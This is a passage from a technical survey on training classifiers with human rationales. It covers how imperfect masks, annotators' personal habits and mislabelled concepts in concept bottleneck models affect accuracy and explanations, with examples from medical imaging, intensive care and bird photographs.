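When a classifier is trained with a rationale constraint, an image's label can be right even if its mask is wrong, whereas in segmentation the mask is itself the training target. The prediction loss pulls the classifier back towards whatever predicts the label. This can limit the damage from a bad mask, but it can also lead the model to use a shortcut that the mask fails to exclude.

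Random errors in the outlines average out under some constraints but not others. Suppose a pixel on the rim of a tumour falls inside 70% of the outlines and outside the other 30%. A constraint that penalises the squared difference between the saliency map and the mask is lowest when the pixel's saliency is 0.7, so random errors only blur the edge. Errors do not cancel under a penalty on gradients outside the outline, as the two-feature example showed, so the 30% of outlines that exclude the pixel discourage the model from using part of the tumour.

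The effect of an error also depends on whether the outline is too wide or too narrow. A wide outline can include a shortcut such as a chest drain. If a radiologist instead draws too narrowly, tracing a smooth line round the body of a spiculated nodule, she leaves out the spikes, and the constraint penalises the model for using the sign that made her suspect cancer.

*From Attribution to Action*, by Hong, Chen and colleagues, analyzes these errors mathematically by comparing a model that uses the whole image, one that uses exactly the relevant region, and one that uses only part of that region. When the background changes but the object doesn't, the whole-image model's output changes more than the exact-region model's, so it is more likely to fail in a new setting. The partial-region model is also protected from the background, but its lowest possible error on familiar data is higher than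 the exact-region model's whenever the omitted part contains additional information about the label.

A developer who tests only on scans from the original hospital is more likely to notice masks that are too narrow than masks that are too wide. Narrow masks should lower accuracy on those scans, while wide masks let the model use shortcuts that still work there.

A mask in the wrong place has both faults, since it excludes the disease and includes something else. *Geometrically Constrained Stenosis Editing in Coronary Angiography via Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026) gives some indirect evidence of the harm. It uses vessel masks to guide an image editor that adds artificial narrowings to X-ray images of heart arteries, then trains a detector on the edited images. Moving the masks reduced the detector's performance more than roughening, shrinking or enlarging them did. These masks didn't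 guide a classifier's reasons, but the result fits the experiments of Ghitu and colleagues, in which misplaced masks also lowered accuracy.

### How the RES loss allows for imperfect marks

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, designed a rationale constraint specifically for imprecise and incomplete masks. Annotators mark some pixels as relevant (+1) and some as irrelevant (−1), and leave the rest at 0. In outline, the loss is:

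explanation loss = max(0, mismatch − α) + distance(saliency map, softened marks)

Both parts count only the pixels that someone has marked. The first part calculates the mismatch after converting the saliency map to +1s and −1s at a threshold. The threshold is the one that makes the map agree with as many marks as possible. The second part compares the original, continuous map with the softened marks. Gao and colleagues use both parts because saliency maps are continuous and human marks are binary.

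The slack term, α, allows for inaccuracy in the marks as a whole. The model is penalized only for the amount by which a mismatch exceeds α. Ideally, α would equal the average difference between the annotators' marks and perfect ones. Since nobody knows that difference, developers try several values of α and compare accuracy on held-out data. The same α applies to every image, however careful its annotator was.

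Softening the marks deals with inaccurate boundaries. One version, RES-G, blurs them with a fixed filter, so that a pixel just outside an outline gets a value between relevant and irrelevant. The other, RES-L, learns its filters during training, so the amount and pattern of softening can adapt to the data. But because training adjusts these filters and the classifier together to reduce the distance between the softened marks and the model's map, it may alter the marks to suit the existing map instead of correcting the model.

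Restricting the penalty to marked pixels deals with incomplete regions. If an annotator marks only two of three lesions, the model can still use the third without penalty. But this works as intended only if annotators also mark what is irrelevant. If a radiologist outlines only the disease, the model can also use any shortcut outside her outline without penalty.

Gao and colleagues tested RES on two tasks using ordinary photographs, distinguishing men from women and natural scenes from urban ones. They trained on 100 human-marked images per task. They compared RES with GRADIA and HAICS, two earlier methods that match saliency maps to the marks more directly. The table gives test accuracy and the overlap between the models' maps and the human marks, measured as intersection over union (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either).

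| Training | Accuracy, men or women | Overlap | Accuracy, scenes | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 68.4% | 13.7% | 93.4% | 38.6% |
| GRADIA | 70.0% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 39.6% |
| HAICS | 69.3% | 17.6% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| RES-G | 71.3% | 23.0% | 95.9% | 46.0% |
| RES-L | 70.4% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 44.6% |

RES improved the maps considerably and raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over training on labels alone. It was 0.4 to 2 points more accurate than the older methods. The learned softening did not improve accuracy over the fixed blur on either task. The slack seems to have mattered little, since the model beat training on labels alone at every value tested, including zero.

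RES had a clearer advantage in the tests with very few images. With only 10 or 20 training images of men and women, GRADIA and HAICS did worse than a model trained on labels alone, while RES did better. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two older methods fitted the errors in the drawn regions too closely. This is plausible, but they did not test it by deliberately adding errors to the regions.

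### Penalising only what lies outside the region

Another way to tolerate loose outlines is to let the model use only part of the region. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four losses on photographs of everyday objects. The masks were rectangular boxes, which inevitably contain some background.

| Loss | Inside the box | Outside the box |
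|---|---|---|
| L1 | Rewards even, high saliency | Penalises saliency |
| PPCE | Rewards high saliency everywhere | No constraint |
| RRR* | No constraint | Penalises saliency |
| Energy | Rewards a larger share of all saliency, wherever it falls in the box | Penalises the remaining share |

RRR* extends the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to other kinds of saliency map. The energy loss is new, and its formula is simple:

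energy loss = −(positive saliency inside the box / all positive saliency)

Suppose an object fills 40 of the 100 cells in a box, and a model's saliency is spread evenly over the object and is zero elsewhere. The energy loss is at its minimum of −1, but the L1 loss still penalises the model for the lack of saliency in the box's 60 background cells. If each side of the box grows by 50%, the box covers 225 cells. The energy loss stays at −1, while the L1 loss now penalises the model for the lack of saliency in 185 background cells.

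Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. As the boxes grew, the saliency maps of models trained with the L1 loss matched the objects' locations less and less well, while those of models trained with the energy loss hardly changed. This is direct evidence that the energy loss is robust to oversized boxes, but the researchers didn't test boxes that were too small or misplaced, and they compared only these two losses. They also didn't place a known shortcut in the added margin. The energy loss would not discourage a model from using one, because it counts all saliency inside the box equally.

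A box that is too small should cause more trouble. If it covers 60% of a tumour and the model relies evenly on the whole tumour, the energy loss is −0.6, and the model can lower it by ignoring the uncovered 40%.

The energy loss also helped when a model could use the background as a shortcut. In one collection of bird pictures, every waterbird in the training set had a water background and every landbird had a land background. Rao and colleagues supplied boxes for 1% of the training images. Accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with L1. When training and test pictures had similar backgrounds, better maps usually came with somewhat worse classification.

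Faruqui and Dubey (2026) applied a similar idea to chest X-rays in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*. They kept the strongest half of each saliency map and penalised the share of it outside radiologists' boxes. They trained 224 networks, covering seven diseases, four penalty strengths and eight training methods (seven versions of the constraint, and labels alone).

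They describe the loss as robust to noisy annotations because it doesn't require the model to use the whole box. They base this claim on the loss's design and did not test it by altering boxes. The argument is good for boxes that include healthy tissue, but it doesn't cover boxes that miss disease or surround the wrong thing.

Median accuracy was stable as the penalty grew stronger, but average accuracy fell slightly and results varied more. A larger share of all saliency lay inside the boxes, but a smaller share of the strongest saliency did, even though the loss was meant to increase that share. The saliency maps also touched fewer of the boxes. One possible explanation is that a model can satisfy this kind of loss by concentrating on one lesion and ignoring the others, because the loss merges all the boxes on an image into one region.

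### Marking what the model missed or what it should ignore

Annotators have limited time, so it matters whether they help a model more by marking what it should use or what it should ignore. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared the two on small pictures of clothing with a bright square in one corner. One set of masks marked the clothing, and the other marked the square, which the model should ignore. In one version of the data the square was in a random corner, and in the other its position depended on the type of clothing.

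| Training | Accuracy, random corner | Overlap with clothing | Accuracy, corner tied to type | Overlap with clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 87.7% | 0.27 | 88.0% | 0.21 |
| Clothing marked | 85.2% | 0.44 | 84.5% | 0.44 |
| Square marked | 85.5% | 0.65 | 86.2% | 0.70 |

Overlap is the Dice score between the saliency map and the clothing. Marking the square improved the maps more than marking the clothing, and reduced accuracy less. Hagos and colleagues conclude that annotators should concentrate on spurious regions. The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues supports this, since the gradient penalty worked far better on clothing with misleading squares than HINT, which rewards right reasons.

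But both kinds of marking lowered accuracy in this experiment, by 1.8 to 3.5 points. The test pictures also contained squares, so some of the drop may come from the model no longer using a cue that still worked. The masks were perfect, which Hagos and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

In medicine, marking spurious evidence also requires someone to notice the shortcut first. A radiologist can easily mark a hospital's metal token, but she may not know that the image's texture also reveals the scanner. If she wrongly marks a faint lesion as irrelevant, the constraint trains the model to ignore real disease. If she is marking relevant regions instead and misses a lesion, the harm depends on whether the loss penalises the model for using anything she left unmarked.

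### Filling in, supplementing or replacing the expert's mask

Experts often outline regions on only some slices of a three-dimensional scan. In *DUE*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024) fill in the missing outlines with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images from random noise. The model fills each gap several times, and the constraint counts less where the results vary. This accounts for uncertainty in the filled-in outlines, but not for errors in the expert's own outlines, which guide the filling.

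The method was tested on lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI, and the task was to tell nodules from surrounding tissue. The fairest comparison is between three versions of the same 3D network. The table gives average precision and the overlap with the radiologists' outlines.

| Training | Average precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.817 | 14.3% |
| Direct matching to outlines | 0.798 | 31.5% |
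| DUE | 0.878 | 33.3% |

Direct matching more than doubled the overlap without improving classification, while DUE improved both. Zhao and colleagues also report that DUE did much better than RES, but RES ran on a single slice of each scan, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the losses handle imperfect masks.

DUE also did best on pancreatic tumours, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.968 for labels alone. That result is less convincing because the scans with tumours came from one public collection and the normal scans from another. As in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network could have learned to recognise the source of a scan.

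In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined radiologists' masks with self-supervision, in which the model learns from its own output without an expert. Their method, H-EGL, penalises a model when its maps for different diseases resemble one another. They tested it on four findings in chest X-rays.

The original model, without either constraint, had an AUC of 0.881. Adding only the radiologists' masks gave 0.884, adding only self-supervision gave 0.893, and adding both also gave 0.893. The masks did not measurably improve the AUC when added to self-supervision. They may have improved F1, which rose from 0.676 with self-supervision alone to 0.694 with both, but the results varied by 0.012 to 0.019 between runs.

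Shu and colleagues also showed that the hybrid model did better than competing models on noisy X-rays. However, they added the noise to the test images, not the masks, so this does not show that self-supervision protects a model from a radiologist's mistakes. Self-supervision could also introduce mistakes, because two diseases may affect the same part of the lung, and a penalty on similar maps would then discourage the model from using the right place for both.

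In their 2026 method, ALIGN, Hong and colleagues replace the expert's masks with those of a second network, called a masker, which learns which parts of an image to keep. Training rewards the masker when the classifier is confident about the right label from the kept part but not from the rest, and it also favours small, smooth masks. The classifier learns to match its saliency map to the masker's output, and the two networks are trained in turn.

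Hong and colleagues compared the learned masks with two substitutes on eight sets of photographs. One substitute was masks from SAM, a general segmentation model that has no information about the task, and the other was the brightness of each pixel. Average accuracy across the eight sets was 82.8% with no mask matching, 82.1% with SAM's masks, 82.4% with brightness and 84.2% with learned masks. So although SAM is a capable model, using its masks was slightly worse than using no masks, and no better than using brightness.

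Unlike an expert's masks, learned masks depend on the classifier's confidence, so if a chest drain makes the classifier confident, the masker will tend to keep the drain. Even so, when Hong and colleagues trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another, ALIGN beat four other methods in 8 of 12 combinations. They did not test it on medical images or compare it with training on masks drawn by people.

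## Learning one expert's habits

The studies of faulty masks mostly used errors that researchers had added. Real experts also have stable habits, and a model trained on one expert's judgments can learn those habits along with medical knowledge. The most detailed clinical example is an intensive-care study that trained models on experts' labels alone. The experts gave no reasons for their labels, so the study is only indirect evidence about rationales.

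### Eleven consultants and the same 60 cases

Sylolypavan and colleagues used 60 hourly patient records from an intensive-care unit in Glasgow. Each record gave six measurements: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support the circulation), the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate. Eleven consultants independently graded how ill each patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Agreement between the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

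The researchers then trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's grades. They ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half were from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed slightly more about the patients who died (Fleiss' kappa 0.267) than about those who left alive (0.174). Other kinds of model gave comparable results.

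The models also weighted the six measurements differently. Consultant C4's model relied most on noradrenaline when determining whether a patient should be graded A, C2's relied most on the oxygen concentration, and C10's used both more evenly. C10's model correctly predicted the fewest discharges and C2's and C4's the most, so two models could be equally likely to classify a patient as stable while relying on different measurements.

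### Consistent experts who disagree

Some consultants' grades were easier to learn than others'. Sylolypavan and colleagues measured this "learnability" by splitting each consultant's 60 cases into five parts. They trained a model on four parts, checked how well it reproduced the same consultant's grades on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested the model on every part. The F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. Because each case gets exactly one grade, these scores equal the share of grades the model got right.

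High learnability suggests that a consultant applied a fairly simple rule consistently, but it does not show that the rule was right. If a consultant graded every patient B, a model could learn to predict the grades perfectly, but they would be useless. Low learnability is also ambiguous, because a model with only 48 training cases might fail to find a subtle rule even if the consultant always applied it correctly. The researchers plan to measure consistency directly by having some cases graded twice.

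Consultants C2 and C8 were both highly learnable, but they used the scale very differently:

| | C2 | C8 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's C grades, Glasgow | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Model's C grades, Bern | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Consultant's E grades, Glasgow | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Model's E grades, Bern | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Each model reproduced its consultant's habits on patients in another country. C8 gave an E to only one of the 60 Glasgow patients, and C8's model gave an E to about 39 of the 2,600 patients in Bern, although 1,300 of those 2,600 were about to die. The kappa between the two models was 0.27. Discarding inconsistent experts would not resolve this disagreement, because both consultants would pass the consistency test. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be clinically valid and worth keeping.

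### Does it help to keep only the learnable experts?

Developers often handle disagreement by majority vote. A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants had an F1 of 0.254 on the Bern patients. When Sylolypavan and colleagues took the vote only among consultants with learnability above 0.7, F1 rose to 0.438, higher than for almost all the individual models. They conclude that developers should check learnability before seeking a consensus.

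The improvement is large, but 0.438 is still poor. Half the Bern patients left alive, so grading everyone A would have scored 0.50.

The scoring method also makes the comparison hard to interpret. The consultants had graded how ill patients were, but the test was about what happened to them in the next hour. Only an A counted as correct for a patient who left, and only an E for one who died. Grading a patient B counted as an error if the patient then moved to an ordinary ward, even if B was a fair description. This favours experts who often use the ends of the scale. C2 and C4 were both in the highly learnable group, and their models predicted discharge most often. The smaller group may therefore have done better because its members gave more As, whether or not they were more consistent.

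A second experiment gives some support to this explanation. For 1,064 Bern patients, the researchers converted the grades to numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged each model's predictions over five hours, giving more weight to the later ones. Under a strict rule, only an average of exactly 1 counted as predicting discharge, and only an average above 4 as predicting death. The selected consultants' consensus again did much better than the consensus of all the consultants under this rule. It did only slightly better under a lenient rule, which counted averages up to 3 as discharge and averages of 4 or more as death. The correlation between a consultant's learnability and the model's score on outside patients was 0.64 under the strict rule and −0.51 under the lenient one. With only 11 consultants, these correlations are very uncertain, but the change of sign is a reason not to treat learnability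 as a general measure of quality.

Because the sample is small, some consultants may also have passed or failed the learnability threshold by luck. On 60 cases, a learnability of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which covers most of the range between the best and worst consultants. Comparing the selected group with randomly chosen groups of the same size would better show whether selecting for learnability helped.

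### What the consultants' reasons could add

The importance scores describe the models, and the consultants may have reasoned differently. Very ill patients often need both noradrenaline and extra oxygen, so a random forest can use one measurement in place of the other. A few unusual patients among 60 could change which one it relies on more. If C4 had said which measurements mattered, a rationale constraint could have helped select among rules that fitted the grades equally well.

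It would then matter whether developers trained one model per expert or pooled everyone's reasons. Suppose two consultants grade patients using two standardised measurements with a correlation of 0.5. One uses only oxygen and marks noradrenaline as irrelevant, and the other does the reverse. With a gradient penalty, separate linear models can learn both rules exactly, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each penalty falls on a measurement that the consultant doesn't use. If the developers pool the grades and masks equally, the model gives both measurements the same weight:

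w = 0.75 / (1.5 + λ/2)

Each weight is 0.50 without the rationales (λ = 0) and falls to 0.375 at λ = 1. The conflicting masks penalize both weights, as the half-swapped masks did in the earlier two-feature example, so the pooled model responds too weakly to both measurements.

Separate models would avoid this, but each would reproduce its own consultant's habits more closely, and their predictions might differ more. If the consultants all named the same textbook sign but relied on different ones, the constraint could instead make the models more alike than the consultants are.

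Researchers have trained models on individual people's explanations of their judgments about text. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each judgment in writing. They first tested whether a classifier could identify the person from the label and explanation, after reducing the influence of the sentences themselves. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 examples. Averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each pair of sentences and leaves what the person does repeatedly, so a habit that is hard to see in one explanation can be a strong signal across a dataset.

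Chen and colleagues then trained a separate add-on to a language model for each person, using that person's labels and explanations. In a second stage, they showed the model two people's explanations for the same label on the same sentences and trained it to prefer the target person's. This made the imitation more recognisable than the first stage alone. However, the four people also differed in the length of their explanations and in how often they used words such as "might". A model trained this way on a doctor's explanations could therefore pick up the doctor's writing style but not how the doctor weighs evidence.

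In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report a much larger benefit on the same collection of sentences. Their earlier model, which predicted each person's labels without explanations, had an F1 of 70.5%. Two versions that also learned to write the person's explanations reached 92.3% and 93.9%. The gain is hard to interpret because the prompts used to train the explanation writer included the person's actual labels. The test set also had only 50 items, and they did no significance tests. Neither study involved clinicians. Learning to write someone's explanation also does not necessarily change the evidence a model uses for the label.

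More often, developers pool people's reasons before training. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disagreeing Rationales* that methods for training on highlighted words usually assume one correct label and one rationale chosen by majority vote. In the English hate-speech collection they used, agreement on which words to highlight was only 0.49 on a chance-corrected scale, so pooling discards a lot of variation between people.

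### Where habits come from

The 11 consultants in the intensive-care study all worked at the same hospital, so local practice cannot fully explain their differences. Some habits may come from how a person sees. In *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*, Wang, Manassi and colleagues (2022) showed 13 radiologists an artificial tumour against a mammogram for half a second, then asked them to adjust another shape to match it. Each radiologist tended to misjudge certain shapes in their own way. The correlation between two halves of the same radiologist's errors was 0.37, compared with 0.22 between different radiologists. When seven radiologists rated whether CT images of lesions looked real or computer-generated, the corresponding figures were 0.56 and 0.22.

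Untrained students were about as accurate as the radiologists on both tasks, but their errors were less consistent, with within-person correlations of 0.30 and 0.34. Wang and colleagues suggest that training and experience may partly explain the radiologists' stronger personal biases. Neither task was a diagnosis, but someone who regularly misperceives a shape will probably also draw it wrongly. Errors were also positively correlated between radiologists, and adding more readers would not remove the errors they shared.

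People also differ in how much they mark. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) suggests that when each text has only one annotator, how much of the text that person tends to highlight probably affects what the model learns. The same should apply to radiologists who habitually draw tight or loose outlines.

An expert's habit is not always a mistake. Medical Economics' *Emergency department admission rates vary widely among physicians, study finds* (2024) describes a study of 2.1 million visits to emergency departments for US veterans. Patients whose doctors admitted more people to hospital were more likely to go home within 24 hours, but no less likely to die within 30 days. A model trained on a high-admitting doctor's decisions would probably recommend more short hospital stays, and the habit would not show up in mortality figures.

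Social background can influence the reasons people give even when they agree on the answer. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked 744 people to label short texts and highlight the words that supported each label. The participants formed six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). The researchers compared highlights only on texts that all six groups had labelled the same way. The highlights still differed systematically between groups, and on reviews, young Black participants' highlights matched other people's least.

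Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 language models on labels alone and estimated which words each had used. On reviews, the models generally matched older participants' reasons better than those of younger participants of the same ethnicity, except for young White participants in one dataset. The differences were modest, with an average match of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 and an average gap of 0.054 between the best- and worst-matched groups. The groups hardly differed on common-sense questions. Larger models predicted labels better, but they usually matched people's reasons less well and did not match the groups more evenly.

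How closely a model matched a group's reasons was also unrelated to how well it predicted that group's labels, so checking accuracy by group would not have revealed the difference. These models had no rationale constraint. A constraint based on one group's highlights would presumably push a model further towards that group, but the study did not test this or whether clinicians' reasons differ in the same way.

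### The order in which experts see cases

The layout of a task can change people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people judged 40.0% of tweets offensive when they answered two questions on one screen, but 33.8% when the questions came in one particular order.

The previous case matters too. *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* (Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues, 2021) found that, in the shape-matching task, radiologists' judgments moved on average 13% towards the shape they had just seen. The effect occurred only when the two shapes were similar and near each other on the screen, and faded over one or two cases. *Path Dependency in Physician Decisions* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors' treatment decisions for successive patients in real emergency departments were positively correlated. The correlation was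 stronger when the current case was more uncertain or the doctor was tired or less experienced.

Evidence from complete mammogram readings is weaker. In *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* (Alamudun, Paulus and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists and seven trainees read 100 cases, each in a different random order. Adding information about the previous case improved predictions of the three radiologists' decisions from an average F1 of 0.43 to 0.50, but slightly worsened predictions for the four more advanced trainees. The researchers tested many combinations of factors on few readers, so some of the reported effects may be due to chance.

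When experts correct a model's explanations, the order in which they see them could matter more, because early impressions of the model may affect how carefully they check later explanations. Earlier findings on this conflicted. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports two larger experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The model was fictitious, which let the researchers control when its errors appeared.

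In the first experiment, 359 people each checked a model's boxes on 40 photographs. The model's boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. In all three groups, participants' final boxes covered about three-quarters of the correct area. The order of the errors had its clearest effect on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. There, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. Early errors seem to have made people slightly more sceptical.

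The second experiment, with 354 people, tested whether such impressions persisted after an update. In the first session, the boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model was supposedly updated, and all saw the same second session. In that session, the groups did not differ significantly in their agreement with the model, and hardly differed in the accuracy of their corrections.

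A photograph's difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, the final boxes covered 88% of the correct area on easy photographs and 62% on difficult ones. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to this kind of training. That is reasonable for lay people locating faces, but specialists often judge subtler images, and order affected agreement mainly on difficult photographs. The participants also could not resize the boxes, so the experiments did not test whether order makes people draw them too tightly or too loosely.

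Developers can reduce the risk with little effort by giving each expert the cases in a different random order. The influence of the previous case then varies between experts and behaves more like random error. If all the experts see the cases in the same order, they may all make the same mistakes as a result.

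## Errors in named findings and coded reasons

Experts often record their reasons by choosing from a list. For example, a radiologist might tick "irregular border", or a loan officer might enter the code for "too much debt". These reasons can be wrong, and the harm depends on whether a model computes its answer from them or only reports them alongside it. Researchers have tested this mainly on photographs of birds and other animals, with errors that software added, so the size of the effect in clinics is uncertain.

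### From image to findings to diagnosis

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known design. A network first scores an image for each finding on an expert's list, such as "irregular border". Researchers call these findings concepts. A second, usually much simpler, model then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. In training, the explanation loss is the sum of the losses for the individual findings.

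This is a rationale constraint. It is stricter in one way than a penalty on a saliency map, because the image can affect the diagnosis only through the scores.

The concept bottleneck models were tested on 36,369 knee X-rays labelled for ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Their typical error in grading arthritis was 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species labelled for 112 attributes, such as wing colour, they misidentified 20% to 24% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

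Developers can train the two stages in three ways:

- Independent training: the second stage learns from the findings that experts recorded.
- Sequential training: the second stage learns from the scores that the finished first stage produces.
- Joint training: both stages learn at once, so errors in the diagnosis also change how the first stage scores findings.

### What one wrong tick does

Suppose a radiologist ticks "smooth border" for a malignant nodule whose border is irregular. In independent training, this mistake harms both stages. The first stage trains on an irregular border labeled as smooth, so it lowers its irregularity score for similar borders. The second stage trains on a malignant case labeled as having no irregular border, so it gives that finding less weight. For a later patient with an irregular nodule, the model then scores irregularity slightly too low and gives that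 score slightly too little weight.

One wrong tick among thousands hardly matters, but many can make a useful finding look uninformative. Suppose 80% of malignant nodules and 20% of benign ones have irregular borders, so the finding is four times as common in malignant nodules. If annotators record this finding incorrectly for a random 20% of nodules, they will report it in 68% of malignant and 32% of benign nodules, a ratio of 2.1. If they are wrong for 40%, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the finding looks almost useless.

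When annotators make errors, a recorded finding is less likely to be real if the finding is rare. Suppose 5% of nodules have a certain finding and annotators are wrong 20% of the time, whether or not it is present. They will correctly record it in 4% of all nodules and wrongly record it in 19%, so only about one in six of the recorded cases is real.

### Flipped findings in birds and animals

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by randomly flipping recorded findings in the CUB bird photographs and in AwA2, which covers 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The table shows the results of independent training.

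| Findings flipped | Birds: findings right | Birds: species right | Birds: species right after correcting every finding | Animals: kind right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Flipping even 10% of findings lowered accuracy on birds by 16.6 percentage points. Flipping the labels instead did little harm, probably because the second stage was too simple to fit many wrong labels.

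The column with every finding corrected shows how well the second stage works when its inputs are right. After 20% of findings were flipped, the second stage still identified 95.7% of birds, so most of the loss at that level came from wrong scores in the first stage. At 40%, the second stage had also learned poor rules, and correcting every finding then gave lower accuracy than the original model achieved without corrections.

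Accuracy fell unevenly across the findings. About 23% of them lost more accuracy than average, and with 40% of labels flipped, the model was right on only 39.6% of these but on 98.6% of the rest. The vulnerable findings were also the useful ones, since for 189 of the 200 species, the five findings with the most weight were all in this group. Park and colleagues suggest that these findings may be more ambiguous, and that flips overwhelm rare ones. Rarity seems the more likely cause here, because the software flipped every finding at the same rate.

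More realistic errors, such as confusing related findings like different wing colours, gave similar results, though the accuracy of findings fell slightly more when many were wrong.

### Repairs during training

Park and colleagues' main fix during training was sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. With 20% of findings flipped, it raised accuracy on birds from 50.3% to 54.2%. But it also raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with no flips, so it seems to improve training in general rather than correct for bad findings specifically. With 40% flipped, accuracy using this method was only 5.0%.

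In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the loss for findings instead. Their method draws a guess for each finding from the model's current probabilities, and training moves the model towards the expert's record only if the guess differs from it. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability of p, ordinary training makes a change proportional to 1 − p, while the new method's average change is proportional to (1 − p)², which is smaller.

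Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong records distort the updates less in absolute terms, but the reduction is small when the model confidently disagrees with a wrong record. At p = 0.1, for example, the change is 0.81 instead of 0.9.

In their most realistic test, they flipped bird findings more often when annotators had been less sure, from 10% of the most confident records to 40% of the least confident. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.3% with the ordinary loss and from 80.0% to 79.3% with the new one. Again, most of the new method's advantage was present without added errors. The method may still benefit from tolerating noise, because the original records already contain mistakes and routine cropping of training images can remove the feature that a record describes.

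### Right answers from wrong findings

The ordinary loss did much less damage in that experiment than in Park and colleagues' main tests, probably in part because of joint training. When they compared the training methods on animals, flipping 40% of findings reduced the joint model's accuracy on the animals only from 88.8% to 81.7%. But its accuracy on the findings fell from 77.8% to 57.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With independent training, the model still got 75.3% of findings right, but its accuracy on the animals collapsed.

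*Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that several sites train together without pooling their data. At a noise level of 0.6, the findings became much less accurate. But in three of four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on the main task stayed close to normal, so a developer who checked only the diagnoses would miss the problem.

A model can keep its diagnoses right in this way because a score is a number, not just a yes or no. For example, it might score "irregular border" at 0.7 for benign nodules with that finding and 0.9 for malignant ones. A clinician would read both as "present", but the second stage can tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the label that the scores add to the yes-or-no findings:

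leakage = H(label | findings) − H(label | findings and scores)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label still is.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues demonstrated leakage on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) by training models with only one finding each. Jointly trained models predicted severity with typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, depending on the finding, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for models given the radiologists' own value for the same finding. An estimate of a finding should not predict severity better than the finding itself, so the jointly trained models' estimates must have carried other information from the image.

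Leakage was much smaller when Margeloiu and colleagues trained the stages separately. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that leakage also occurs in sequential training and grows as developers add meaningless random concepts. In independent training, the second stage cannot learn a hidden code because it learns only from the experts' ticks.

The CUB bird collection has one crowd worker's findings for each photograph, but most researchers follow Koh and colleagues in replacing them with a majority vote for the species. Every crow then has the same findings, even if its legs are out of view. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the two versions differ on about 18% of findings. A model trained on the voted version can recognise the species first and then reproduce that species'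 standard findings.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this with a model that scored each finding from a small patch of the image. When the model was trained on the voted findings, the highest-scoring patch was near the right place for 80% of head findings but only 18% of body findings, because the model often used the head to infer the rest of the bird. Training on findings for each photograph instead gave 59% for the head and 46% for the body. Adding joint training, again with the voted findings, made the scores more informative about species but cut the accuracy of the findings from 90.4% to 70.6%.

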